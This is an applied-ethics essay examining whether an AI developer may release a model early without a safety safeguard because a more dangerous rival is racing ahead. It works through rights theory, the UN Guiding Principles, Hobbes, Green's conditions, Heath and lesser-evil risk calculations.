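One objection to absolute rights is that rights can conflict. Capriati (2011), in *Human Rights*, imagines that Sam and Luke will both die without a medicine, and that Carl has enough for only one of them. If each has a right to it, Carl can't respect both rights. An absolutist might answer that only rights against interference are absolute, since people can usually respect all of those at once by doing nothing. But in Thomson's case, a driver's brakes fail and he must hit either Lewis or Michael, each of whom has a right that the driver not kill him. Gewirth could reply that the driver intends neither death. This reply saves the absolute right he defends, but only by limiting it so that it doesn't cover accidents, which are what Firm A might cause.

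Firm A may claim that it faces a conflict too, because the people Rival B endangers also have rights. Those people have rights against Rival B, but it is less clear that they have a right to Firm A's protection. Thomson argues that nobody has a right to be saved by others. If a patient who needed a kidney had such a right, it would be stronger than a healthy man's right to keep his spare one, since the patient stands to lose his life. A surgeon could then take the kidney by force. Capriati disagrees, arguing that everyone bears the positive duties that go with each person's human rights, unless constraints they can't change prevent them from acting. On her view, Firm A might have a duty to help people threatened by Rival B, but it wouldn't follow that the firm could endanger other people to do so.

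Absolutism also has trouble with uncertainty, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). To avoid paralysis, an absolutist needs to say how high a chance of killing is too high. Suppose the limit is 3%. Two releases that each carry an independent 2% chance of killing someone are then individually permissible, but together they carry a chance of almost 4%. The absolutist therefore permits each release but forbids the pair, and it isn't obvious what a firm planning both should do.

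The most familiar objection is that it seems monstrous to let a city die to protect one person's right. Gewirth thinks Abrams should still consider the city, but should notice that the terrorists may be bluffing or may not keep their word, and that giving in would encourage others. A developer should have similar doubts. Firm A can't be sure that early release would hold Rival B back, and each developer that drops a safeguard makes it easier for the next to do so. But these are doubts about whether the terrible act would work, so they don't apply if it certainly would.

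Many philosophers therefore prefer *threshold deontology*, on which a right holds against ordinary gains but yields when respecting it would be disastrous. Cook, who calls the view moderate deontology, defends it against Saul Smilansky's complaint that it is a mixture of different kinds of moral theory rather than real deontology. Where the threshold lies matters more than the label. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing one person is permissible to save 1,000 people but not 999. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander asks what follows if the number in danger is one short. It seems someone could pull another person into danger to reach the threshold, then save the whole group by killing an innocent person.

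Nobody knows exactly how dangerous a rival's model is, so a firm that wants to release its own could take a less drastic step and choose a forecast dire enough to justify the release.

Firm A can fairly say that imposing a 2% chance of an accident is less serious than killing someone, so its threshold should be lower, perhaps much lower. But only harm that early release would prevent counts toward the threshold, and in the case as it stands, Rival B's risk is 3% whatever Firm A does.

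### What Firm A would still owe

Even if early release were permissible, the people it endangered might keep their rights. Joel Feinberg gives an example in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). A backpacker caught in a life-threatening blizzard in the mountains breaks into a locked cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. He was right to do this, and he should pay the owner for what he used.

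The owner seems to have kept the right during the blizzard, though one could say instead that it disappeared or had always contained an exception for blizzards. Thomson considers both alternatives in her case of the parent who crosses someone's land to get a sick child to hospital. Suppose the parent destroys plants on which the landowner's livelihood depends. If the landowner had no right to keep the parent off, it is hard to see why the parent should ask permission when there is time, or help pay for the plants afterwards. It is simpler to say that the landowner kept the right and the parent infringed it without violating it.

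The Minnesota court reasoned similarly in *Vincent*, the case of the ship that damaged a dock in a storm. Thomson reports that the court compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food but should pay for it when he can. The court added that if the crew had taken a valuable cable from the dock to hold the ship, nobody would have doubted that the cable's owner could recover its price.

Firm A should be careful about relying on these cases. A firm that releases early to protect its revenue puts lives at risk, while the backpacker only destroyed furniture, and did so to save a life. The backpacker also had nowhere else to go. Thomson holds that even a large benefit doesn't justify infringing a weak right if the same benefit, or one about as large, could be had without infringing any right. So if Firm A says that patients need its model now, it has to explain why it couldn't have supplied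 hospitals under supervision while it finished the safeguard for everyone else.

What the firm would owe depends partly on whom it acted for. Thomson thinks that a parent who crosses the land for his own child generally shouldn't make the landowner pay. If he crosses it for someone else's child, the landowner might fairly share the cost but shouldn't have to pay all of it. A developer that releases early to make the world safer is likewise acting for others. It could perhaps ask taxpayers to contribute to a compensation fund, but it couldn't leave the injured to bear the loss themselves.

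A firm that took this debt seriously would include in the cost of early release the $180 million of expected damage that the safeguard prevents. A developer that bought insurance for all the damage an accident might do and still wanted to release early would at least show some confidence in its own argument. If a developer would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage, its victims would bear part of the cost.

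### Rights that are expensive to respect

Firm A might object that a right can be too expensive to exist. The British political philosopher Maurice Cranston argued in *What Are Human Rights?* (1962) that this is true of many social and economic rights. His best-known example was the right to holidays with pay, which appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Cranston thought that a government could secure rights such as liberty largely by restraining its own officials, but that a poor country couldn't give everyone paid holidays. Since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, he concluded that there was no such human right.

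*The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* bases the contrast on whom people can claim a right from. You can claim a right not to be tortured from everyone, at all times, because each person can refrain from torturing all of humanity at once. You can't claim adequate food from everyone, because no single person or government can feed all who need it. Protection from other people's violence is more like food, since no single agent could guard everybody. On this division, people can claim from Firm A that its model not injure them, but it is much less clear that they can claim that Firm A protect them from Rival B's model.

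But the safeguard requires three months of engineering, so Firm A's duty may look more like providing food than like refraining from torture. Rights against interference often require work too. Phillips (2020) notes in *The Structure of Human Rights* the common view that the right against torture brings duties to aid victims and prosecute torturers. Cranston's distinction between rights that take little to fulfil and rights that take a lot is therefore less clear than it looks. Even so, Firm A's duty is to refrain from releasing the model without the safeguard, which it can do without hiring anybody, by not releasing the model.

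For the same reason, Firm A can't easily argue that its duty is impossible to fulfil. Capriati thinks that a duty must be feasible but can exist however costly it is to fulfil. She contrasts this with Elizabeth Ashford's view that people must help others subsist only when they can do so at reasonable cost. Ashford's limit concerns duties to help, so applying it to a duty not to endanger people would take a further argument.

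When developers say that nobody can slow down in a race, they may only mean that nobody will. The difference matters in Cruft's reply to the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee in *In What Sense Should Respect for Human Rights Be Attainable?* James Nickel had proposed that something is a human right only if an ample majority of countries could implement it today. Brownlee rejects tests like this because human rights are ideals that no government will live up to all the time. Cruft answers that the tests don't require perfection. Any parent can be a good parent at a given moment, so always being one is possible in the relevant sense, even though every parent will predictably fail sometimes. Likewise, each developer can slow down today, and so can all of them together, even if we are confident that they won't.

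In *The Ethics of International Business* (1989), the American business ethicist Thomas Donaldson sets out conditions for fundamental international rights, with companies in mind. Such a right must protect something extremely important that faces substantial and recurrent threats. It must also pass a *fairness-affordability test*, which means that those with duties under the right can ordinarily afford their fair share of the burdens. He thinks companies must avoid depriving people of these rights and must sometimes help protect them, but he doesn't generally require companies to aid people who have already lost them.

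Like Tasioulas's threshold, this test applies to duty-bearers in general, so a bad year wouldn't help Firm A. Firm A might have a better argument from fairness, that it shouldn't have to pay for safety when Rival B doesn't. That argument would be good if the burden were shared, as with rescuing flood victims, but it is weaker when Firm A creates the danger, because reducing that danger was never partly Rival B's job.

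Donaldson also considers companies operating abroad where local practice falls below their home country's standards. If the difference isn't due to poverty, he permits the practice only when the company couldn't do business there without it and it doesn't clearly violate a fundamental right. A company might therefore pay a small bribe to get its goods through customs, but it couldn't lock a factory's fire exits, even if every local competitor did so and no factory could survive otherwise. Rivals' behavior isn't quite the same as a foreign country's accepted practices, but if the principle carries over, Firm A couldn't justify a clear violation of a fundamental right by proving that the market left it no choice.

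### When lack of money is a defence

International law accepts lack of money as an answer to some human rights claims. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), each state must work towards the full realisation of rights such as health and education "to the maximum of its available resources". Lawyers call this *progressive realisation*. A poor country doesn't breach the right to health merely because its hospitals are worse than Norway's. But the covenant's supervisory committee set a minimum in a 1990 General Comment, under which a state that fails to provide essentials such as basic food or primary health care must show that it has made every effort to use the resources it has.

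Courts have been much less forgiving about prisons. In *Poltoratskiy v. Ukraine* (2003), guards had kept a man on death row locked up around the clock in a cramped cell without natural light. The European Court of Human Rights recognised that Ukraine had serious economic problems, but held that lack of resources cannot in principle justify prison conditions bad enough to count as inhuman or degrading treatment. A federal judge in Arkansas had taken a similar view in *Holt v. Sarver* (1970), ruling that any prison system the state ran had to comply with the Constitution.

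Decent cells cost money, just as clinics do, so expense alone can't explain the difference. The state's role in creating the need seems more important. It puts people in prison and stops them from leaving, whereas it usually didn't make its patients ill. A state that can't afford decent cells for all its prisoners can lock up fewer people. Firm A also chooses the activity that creates the danger, and outsiders can't easily get away from it. The comparison has limits, because prisoners depend on the state for everything and are certain to suffer from bad conditions, while Firm A's model will probably hurt nobody. Still, it suggests that a firm short of money has a better excuse for failing to help people than for endangering them.

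### The UN Guiding Principles

These treaties bind states. For companies, the main international standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles create no new legal obligations, but they set out how every business should behave, whatever its size or industry.

Under the Principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility doesn't depend on whether governments fulfil their own duties, and it goes beyond obeying local law. A small company may use simpler procedures than a large one. If a company can't address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and those that would become irreversible if it waited.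 The Principles make no exception for a company whose competitors behave worse.

Under the official commentary, a company may also do good by supporting human rights, but this doesn't offset a failure to respect them in its own operations. For example, a mining company that poisons a river can't make up for it by building schools.

This covers much of what a developer might mean by racing for the sake of safety. The safety research that Firm A's profits pay for, and the good example it can set as market leader, support human rights in the way that building schools would. Preventing Rival B's accident probably does too. The Principles concern harms that a company causes or contributes to, and harms directly linked to it through its business relationships. Unless Firm A has such a connection with Rival B's model, preventing an accident there supports human rights but doesn't offset a failure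 in Firm A's own operations.

The Principles are less clear about a dangerous act that itself protects the people it endangers. Suppose a wildfire is spreading across an island and a ferry company takes on more passengers than its boat can safely carry. The voyage itself saves the passengers, so the company isn't using good works elsewhere to offset the danger. The Principles explain how a company should rank the harms it is involved in, but not how to weigh those harms against a disaster that somebody else will cause. If Firm A could show that early release made the people it endangered safer overall, it could fairly say that the rule against offsetting wasn't written for its case.

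Firm A would still have to carry out what the Principles call *human rights due diligence*. This includes finding out whom the release could harm, consulting them or credible representatives, acting on the findings and reporting how it deals with severe risks. The ferry's captain can tell the passengers that the boat is overloaded and let them decide whether to board, and Firm A can at least publish the 2% figure before the release.

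## The argument that no firm need restrain itself alone

Many managers would find the Guiding Principles unrealistic, because a company's competitors may ignore them. Before the crash of 2008, Allied Irish Banks lent heavily to property developers. Its former chairman, Dermot Gleeson, later told the Irish parliament that if the bank had stopped lending, competitors would have served its customers within a week. Silver and Garofalo quote him in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* as an example of the common thought that nobody can expect one firm to hold back when the others won't.

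Firm A could say the same without denying that outsiders have rights. It might agree that every developer should build the safeguard and object only to building it when the others don't.

### Hobbes on keeping the rules alone

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this objection in *Leviathan* (1651). He sets out "laws of nature", such as keeping agreements and treating others as equals, which people must follow if they want to live in peace. But he writes that someone who followed them where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". For example, if a villager surrounded by robbers throws away his sword, the robbers will keep theirs and take his cattle.

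Hobbes thinks the villager still has obligations, because the laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience. People must sincerely want these laws to take effect and keep trying to bring that about. The laws bind *in foro externo*, or in action, only when people have enough security that others will follow them too. The villager may keep his sword for now, but he should want the village to have a constable. Once a constable has disarmed the robbers, the villager must put his sword away.

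On this view, Firm A could release early only while making a real effort to get a rule that would also bind Rival B. A developer that blamed its rivals for its haste, then lobbied against rules for all of them, would fail even this lenient test. Hobbes is also writing about "certain ruin", which is much worse than a bad quarter. And he thinks fear of the other side's breach can cancel an agreement only if something new causes that fear, since whatever didn't stop a man from promising shouldn't stop him from performing. By the same reasoning, a developer that promised a safeguard when it already had fierce competitors couldn't use that competition as a reason to drop it.

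The exemption may not cover Firm A's conduct toward everyone. Silver and Garofalo point out that Hobbes's *state of nature*, the condition of people with no common authority over them, is relative. In a civil war, a soldier is in a state of nature with the enemy but not with his own side. Firm A and Rival B may have no authority that could make them both build the safeguard. But Firm A shares courts and police with the people who live near its offices, and those people aren't preying on it. Even if Firm A owes Rival B no restraint, it doesn't follow that it owes its neighbors none. The case of people in other countries is less clear, because they may share no effective government with Firm A.

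### Companies without a common government

Velasquez (1992), in *International Business, Morality, and the Common Good*, applied Hobbes to multinational companies. He argued that competing multinationals have no moral obligation to contribute to the international common good unless an international agency can enforce one. His examples of common goods were protecting the ozone layer and avoiding the greenhouse effect. The argument applies only if the companies don't deal with one another repeatedly and can't reliably signal their trustworthiness.

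An invented example shows why the conditions matter. Two companies make refrigerators, and each can switch to a coolant that doesn't damage the ozone layer. Switching costs a company 3 and gives both companies a benefit of 2 each.

| | The other company switches | The other company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | −1 |
| Don't switch | 2 | 0 |

Each company gets 1 more by not switching, whatever the other does. So neither switches and both get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had switched. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

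Now suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and each will switch until the other fails to. A company that always switches gets 1 every year. A company that cheats gets 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards. If *w* is the chance that there will be another year, always switching is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, or 1/(1 − *w*). This is at least 2, the payoff from cheating, when *w* is at least one half. So even selfish companies can cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. Signals can help too, because a company that can recognise a trustworthy partner doesn't have to guess what it will do.

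Velasquez's conditions seem to fit leading AI developers poorly, because these firms release models repeatedly and can publish test results or let outsiders inspect their work. A developer could reply that safety work inside a company is hard to verify, and that if the next model might settle the race for good, there may be no later round to punish cheating. That reply has some merit, but it makes the plea depend on a prediction about one release, so a firm couldn't use it every year.

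Showing that a company would lose by cooperating also doesn't show that it has no obligation to cooperate. A man who owes his sister £5,000 would be richer if he kept the money, but he still has to repay her. Velasquez gets from the first claim to the second by assuming, on what he takes to be the popular reading of Hobbes, that moral obligation doesn't exist in the state of nature. He acknowledges that scholars dispute whether Hobbes believed this. The distinction between conscience and action suggests that Hobbes thought people had at least some obligations there.

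Velasquez found his own conclusion deplorable, and used it to argue for an international enforcement agency. Fleming (1992), in *Alternative Approaches and Assumptions*, called it "disturbing". He replied that the international media watch multinationals, which gives even a selfish company a reason to behave well. Media scrutiny helps less when a developer quietly decides not to run a test than when a company causes a visible oil spill.

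A second response, *International Business and the Common Good* (1992), argues that multinationals have increasingly escaped control by playing governments off against one another. If so, companies are partly responsible for the missing authority. A developer that threatens to move abroad whenever a government proposes a safety rule has a weak claim to be a victim of the lack of rules. Palmer's *Multinational Corporations and the Social Contract* (2001) starts from the same Hobbesian picture of self-interested firms and argues that it may support universal standards that firms could rationally accept. Velasquez could agree, since a company may rationally accept a standard for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

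Even if Velasquez is right about the ozone layer, his argument is hard to extend to Firm A. A refrigerator company that switches alone does little for the ozone layer, but Firm A's safeguard makes outsiders safer even if Rival B does nothing.

### When everyone else is doing it

The American ethicist Ronald Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, offers a more discriminating test. He asks when the fact that an undesirable practice is widespread justifies someone in joining it. In outline, his five conditions are:

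1. Refusing to join in would unavoidably cause serious harm to us or to people we are responsible for.
2. Joining in would not itself do serious harm to others.
3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave badly.
4. Refusing would not lead others to stop.
5. Refusing would unavoidably lead to greater harm than joining in.

Green uses "unavoidably" to mean that someone has weighed the alternatives reasonably and impartially. The harm is avoidable if a company could stay out of a corrupt practice by cutting its dividend, but unavoidable if every way of staying out would close the company. He adds that the first condition may sometimes even require a manager to go along with the practice when people depend on her.

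The third and fourth conditions go beyond the immediate effects of an act. Green asks what would happen if it became public knowledge that people may act this way in these circumstances, even if nobody will find out. He applies this to a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a murderer offers to spare twenty people if someone will kill one. For Green, the fifth condition can't settle the case by itself. It seems to support killing the one, because refusing would lead to more deaths, but a public rule of giving in to such offers would invite other murderers to make them.

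One of Green's business cases is a bribe to a customs official. Suppose an official won't release a shipment of spare parts without a small payment, every importer pays, and refusing would close the business without changing the custom. The payment might then meet the first four conditions. It would fail the first if the firm could use another port, the second if it got contaminated food past an inspector, and the fourth if the firm were so large that its refusal would shame other importers into refusing. Green also notes prudential reasons for refusing, since a firm that won't pay may discourage further extortion, and one that does may damage its policies and its standing at home.

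Infant formula is a more serious case. Companies marketed it in poor countries, where many mothers had only dirty water to mix it with, or diluted it to make it last. Babies fell ill and some died. A company that withdrew would lose sales while its competitors went on selling, and the loss could be large. That loss counts under Green's first condition, but he thinks the marketing fails his second because of the harm to babies, and meeting the first condition doesn't make up for failing the second.

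Beer advertising, another of his cases, is harder to judge by these conditions. A teenager sees adverts from many brewers, so it is difficult to trace his drinking to any one of them. A brewer can therefore claim more plausibly than a formula company that its own adverts do little harm. The claim is weaker if the brewer aims its adverts at teenagers, or if it is the market leader and others would follow its example.

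A formula company might still appeal to the fifth condition and say that more babies would die if it left the market to less careful sellers. Green demands that such claims be proved beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. He calls the fifth the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose leaders often argued that they had to cooperate with the Germans to prevent even worse suffering. Green thinks their argument was logically valid but usually turned out to be factually wrong. If people under such pressure, with every reason to want the truth, could misjudge the consequences of refusing, a company that profits from staying in the market should be very cautious about its own judgement.

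### What Green means by a justification

Green calls an act justified if the person who does it doesn't deserve blame or punishment. The more common definition is that an act is justified if it isn't wrong. The two definitions often agree, but they can give different results when someone has a complete excuse. If the grocer threatened by mobsters deserves no blame for firing his employee, Green's definition seems to make the firing justified and not merely excused.

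Green could reply that to excuse the grocer is to withhold blame the grocer still deserves, as Green's own definition of an excusable act implies. The difference would then depend on whether hardship removes the blame a person deserves or only gives others a reason not to express it. That question is hard to settle, and the first condition depends on it. That condition, serious loss to oneself, is a typical ground for an excuse, whereas the other four concern effects on other people, which are typical grounds for a justification. So a firm that met all five might have shown only that it deserves no blame, and it would need a further argument before telling its engineers that they may not refuse to take part.

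Richard De George objects to the whole approach in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). He observes that children try this argument on their parents without success, and that Abraham knew better than to try it on God. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it held ten just men, and didn't claim that its people were just because they all behaved alike.

Green's conditions do not depend on how many people are doing something, so the objection does not work against him as it does against anyone who thinks that popularity makes an act right. His conditions concern what would be lost by refusing and what refusing would change, and the conduct of others matters only because it affects these two things. In *Everyone's Doing It*, his rejoinder to De George, Green (1991) refers to his reading of the philosopher Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative as a metaphor about making laws. A lawmaker could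 ban bribery and still make an exception for a doctor who pays a guard to let an ambulance through. The exception would cover everyone in the doctor's position, whether or not bribery was common.

### What competition does relax

Rivals' conduct can matter, though De George's examples could suggest that it never does. Heath (2007) argues in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* that competition suspends some ordinary moral rules. The owner of a petrol station may cut his prices and take customers from the station across the street without asking how he would feel if its owner did that to him. Managers may bargain hard, and investors may pull their money out of a failing firm. This is bad for the losers, but it benefits buyers and produces prices that show how scarce things are.

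Heath thinks these permissions extend only as far as the benefits that justify them. Runners may beat one another by training harder but not by taking steroids, even though both tactics force rivals to follow. Competition likewise gave paprika makers in Hungary a reason to adulterate their spice in 1994, but it did not permit them to do so. Some makers ground up old paint, much of it containing lead, and added it to the paprika to improve its colour. Others came under pressure to do the same, and an epidemic of lead poisoning followed.

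He therefore tells companies not to profit from market failures, such as *externalities*, the costs that a firm pushes onto people outside the transaction. Heath mentions threats to safety as an example of an externality. He also says companies shouldn't lower their standards because a rival has, or oppose rules that would correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they lobbied against mandatory seat belts. He accepts that a manager faces a pressure that a surgeon doesn't, since one surgeon's unnecessary operations don't force others to perform them. But in his view a rival's misconduct is at best an excuse, "never a justification".

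On this account, competition changes what Firm A owes to Rival B but not what it owes to outsiders. Firm A does nothing wrong if Rival B goes bankrupt because customers prefer Firm A's model. But if that model injures a stranger because it lacked a safeguard, the benefits of competition don't justify the injury, because they come from better products and lower prices, not from missing safeguards.

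Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, denies that Heath has shown markets to have a separate morality, and argues that ordinary moral norms can account for competitive behaviour. Heath draws on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who thinks that what competitors do to one another is usually wrong pro tanto but perhaps permissible all things considered. This dispute does little to help Firm A, because whichever side is right, the firm is forbidden to push danger onto outsiders, either by Heath's version of market morality or by the ordinary rule against endangering strangers.

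Firm A has two better replies to Heath. He admits his rules are so demanding that competition would probably prevent any corporation from following all of them in the near term. He presents them as an ideal, and a firm may reasonably ask what it must do in the meantime. Part of the answer may be that some departures from the rules are much worse than others. Selling paprika that contains lead, for example, is much worse than putting a misleading label on a fat-free snack.

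The second reply is that Heath objects to *uncompensated* costs, because his theory rests on economic efficiency. If Firm A bought full insurance for everyone its model might injure, and early release passed a cost-benefit test, Heath's rule against exploiting market failures does not seem to forbid the release. Someone who thinks money can't make up for a death will see this as a weakness in the theory.

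Silver and Garofalo describe an example from a later article by Heath that shows how close his view comes to Green's. Around 2009, a loophole in American regulations rewarded pulp and paper companies for burning more fossil fuel. The companies took the money to avoid bankruptcy, although the damage to the environment was clear. On Silver and Garofalo's reading, Green thinks agents in a state of nature are justified, while Heath thinks they are only excused. If Heath is right, the paper companies still owe repair for the damage.

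### Fair shares and one's own dangers

Suppose each household in a village owes a day's work on the dyke that keeps out the sea. If nobody else turns up, one man's work will leave the dyke full of holes, so he can reasonably go home, and he no longer owes anyone that day's work. But if his neighbours are pouring paint into the stream, he still may not pour in his own, because someone downstream drinks the water. His duty not to pollute the stream, unlike his duty to work on the dyke, mostly doesn't depend on what others do.

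Taxes and train fares resemble the dyke. Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, imagines a widget market in which customers buy purely on price and a tax costs more per widget than any producer's profit margin. One large producer stops paying the tax and cuts its price, so the others must either evade it too or sell at a loss. Many philosophers think people must obey the law because it is unfair to benefit from others' obedience without contributing. Hughes points out that this argument doesn't tell the honest producers what to do, since evading the tax is unfair to everyone who pays it, while paying makes them victims of unfairness themselves.

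In his own answer, Hughes separates laws that directly define people's rights to use money and physical resources from other laws. Every business relies on such rights whenever it expects others to leave its money and machines alone. He argues that a company must obey the laws that define them even if that means letting the business fail, because it couldn't consistently endorse others' breaking them under the same pressure. Fairness or self-preservation may sometimes justify breaking other laws. When a law only repeats a moral duty that would exist without it, whether a breach is justified depends on the weight of that duty. So for a safety duty that exists independently of the law, the unfairness of paying for safety when Rival B doesn't can't settle whether a company may breach it.

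Treating safety as a common burden has some merit, because some precautions work only if everyone takes them. Suppose Firm A could spend three months stopping its model from explaining how to make a certain poison, but Rival B's free model already explains it to anyone who asks. Firm A's filter might then protect nobody. Green quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier as saying that if the only reason to refrain is to avoid bad consequences that will happen anyway, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". Firm A could add that careful developers earn public trust that also benefits careless ones, so Rival B is free-riding on Firm A's efforts.

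But the last point is a complaint against Rival B, and Firm A's response to it would harm outsiders, who aren't free riding. A restaurant whose competitor evades taxes has been treated unfairly, but it still can't recover the money by serving its customers spoiled fish.

Firm A would still have to protect people from a 2% chance of grave harm if it were the only AI company in the world. A man living alone on the coast, by contrast, would have no share of a village dyke to build, because there would be no village. Firm A's duty to build the safeguard therefore can't be just a share of something that developers owe together.

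This suggests that developers have duties of both kinds. The duty to fund shared safety research, or to keep to a common limit that protects people only if every firm respects it, may depend on enough other firms doing the same. Until they do, a developer's duty may be the one Hobbes describes, to keep trying in earnest for an arrangement that would work. The duty to fix a danger in its own model doesn't depend on other firms when the fix would make people safer by itself. A single precaution can protect people partly by itself and partly only if other firms take it too. The poison filter then suggests a useful test, which is to ask how much protection would remain if the developer's rivals did nothing. In Firm A's case all of it would remain, since the total risk would still fall by about 1.75 percentage points.

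### Green's conditions applied to Firm A

Firm A could still argue that its conduct passes Green's test. Its case is likely to be strongest on the first and fourth conditions. It probably wouldn't meet the first if waiting three months would merely reduce its profits. It might if waiting would force the company to close and put thousands of people out of work, but it would first have to consider whether it could borrow money, release a less capable model or ask its largest customers to wait.

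The second condition is much harder to meet, because Firm A would have to show that a 2% risk of a grave accident isn't serious. Firm A will point out that its model has a 98% chance of hurting nobody. But most tins of formula presumably hurt nobody either, and a company that sold millions of them could still expect some babies to die. Firm A makes one release instead of millions of sales, so it may avoid doing any harm, but an accident would gravely harm people who never bought anything from it.

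The third condition partly favors Firm A, because Rival B will release its model anyway and needs no encouragement. But Green also asks about the rule Firm A would be making public, which is roughly that a developer may leave out a major safeguard when a rival does. Other developers could use the same rule, and each one that did would give the next another rival to point to. A narrower rule, limited to firms facing certain closure, would do less damage if outsiders could check whether a firm qualified, which would require Firm A to open its accounts.

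Firm A meets the fourth condition as far as Rival B is concerned, because the case assumes that nothing Firm A does will change Rival B's plans. A real developer would need evidence for this, since two firms could each believe that the other will never wait, and both be wrong. Firm A could find out more by publicly offering to delay its release if Rival B does the same and lets an outside inspector confirm it. If Rival B refuses, Firm A has better evidence that Rival B's plans are fixed. Firm A should also consider whether waiting might influence other developers or a government that is deciding what to require of them.

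Firm A's own figures count against it on the fifth condition, because the total risk is lower if the firm waits. To meet Green's standard, the firm would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that waiting would put people in greater danger, for instance because a worse developer would take its place.

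## The argument that a worse developer would take its place

If Firm A could prove that releasing early would keep a more dangerous company from leading the industry, it would have a better defence than its own losses could provide, because the defence would rest on the same interest in outsiders' safety that its duty protects. This argument is therefore the best candidate for a true override of the duty.

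### A lesser-evil justification

A fire officer may burn down an empty barn to stop a wildfire from reaching a village. This is a lesser-evil justification, and it depends on several facts at once. The fire must be heading for the village, burning the barn must be likely to stop it, no hose can be available that would do the same job, and the village must matter much more than the barn. Firm A's version has four premises:

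1. Rival B is the more dangerous developer.
2. If Firm A waits, Rival B will gain so much that the total risk to outsiders goes up.
3. Firm A has no less harmful way to prevent this.
4. The reduction in risk is large enough to justify endangering people.

A gun dealer may say that if he turned a customer away, the shop next door would sell the man the same gun, or that it would sell him a bigger one. Both are *replaceability arguments*, but only the second can support a lesser-evil justification, which requires that refusing the sale would lead to more harm.

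Rival B's risk is higher, but releasing without the safeguard shrinks the difference. Firm A's risk would be 0.2% with the safeguard, a fifteenth of Rival B's, and is 2% without it, two thirds of Rival B's. Early release therefore gives up most of the safety advantage that was the reason to prefer Firm A in the lead. A developer that keeps dropping safeguards to stay ahead of worse developers may become as dangerous as they are.

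A firm can test whether it believes this argument. Helen Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that someone with a lesser-evil justification is usually required to act on it, unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice. The fire officer, for example, can't just let the village burn. If Frowe is right, Firm A should ask whether it would still release early if that lost it a modest amount of money. If it would wait, it probably doesn't believe its own argument.

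### The break-even calculation

With independent accidents, early release carries a total risk of 4.94%, compared with 3.19% for waiting if Rival B's risk stays at 3%. If Rival B's risk rises to *q* instead, the total for waiting is 1 − 0.998 × (1 − *q*). The two options are equally dangerous when

1 − 0.998 × (1 − *q*) = 0.0494,

which gives *q* = 1 − 0.9506/0.998, or about 4.75%. So a three-month delay by Firm A would have to make Rival B more than half as dangerous again before waiting became the worse choice.

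That figure assumes Firm A knows what effect the delay will have. If there is only a one in five chance that waiting affects Rival B at all, then in the cases where it does, Rival B's risk would have to reach nearly 12% for the two options to be equally risky.

Breaking even isn't enough either, because Firm A would be endangering people for no gain. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years at OpenAI to set out when racing might be justified. He thinks a seriously risky act wouldn't be justified if its benefits were 1.1 times its downsides, but might be if they were ten times as large and the developer was confident that its estimates weren't off by a factor of ten. Early release adds 1.8 percentage points to Firm A's own risk. To meet a tenfold standard, it would have to take about 18 points off Rival B's, so Rival B's risk would otherwise have to rise from 3% to about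 21%. Saunders offers ten as a rough number, but a much smaller multiple would still put the required risk well above 4.75%.

The calculation also assumes that the two accidents are independent, which may be unfair to Firm A. Both models might have the same security hole, so that any criminal who could exploit it in one could exploit it in the other. If every event that would cause Firm A's accident would also cause Rival B's, the chance of at least one accident is 3% whether or not Firm A waits. The safeguard would then not reduce the total risk, and any increase in Rival B's risk would make waiting worse. The risks of real models probably overlap somewhat, since developers train them in similar ways. But Firm A would have to show that Rival B's model poses the danger that Firm A's safeguard removes.

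### What evidence could support it

Rival B's model doesn't become more dangerous just because Firm A's is late. The delay has to lead to something else that raises the risk. For example, hospitals and power companies might connect Rival B's model to their systems while they wait for Firm A's, so that a fault in it would do more damage. Or Rival B might spend its extra revenue on a more capable successor and test that one just as badly.

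Firm A could look for evidence of each. Sales records from earlier delays might show whether customers left and whether they came back. Rival B's published test results and incident record would be some evidence of how careful it is, and findings from an outside evaluator who had tested both companies' models would be much stronger evidence. Firm A's staff are a less reliable source. They know their own precautions in detail and their rival's mostly by rumour, so they would tend to think their firm was safer even if the two were equally careful.

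Saunders warns developers to check whether the race is really close before they speed up. He adds that a competitor close behind may have got there by copying the leader, which would let it follow but not necessarily overtake.

Firm A's delay could instead make Rival B safer. With Firm A out of the market for three months, Rival B might feel less hurried and run another round of tests. Once Firm A had a working safeguard, customers and regulators could ask Rival B why it didn't have one. If the delay has this effect, the argument fails no matter how bad Rival B is.

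The argument also holds only if early release keeps the worse developer from taking the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that at most one side can win a race between the United States and China, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. Companies have no such guarantee either. If Firm A drops its safeguard and Rival B takes the lead anyway, outsiders face the added risk as well as the worse developer.

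### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers discussed this reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a young chemist in poor health who can't find work. He has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would otherwise go to a man with no such scruples, who would pursue the work more zealously.

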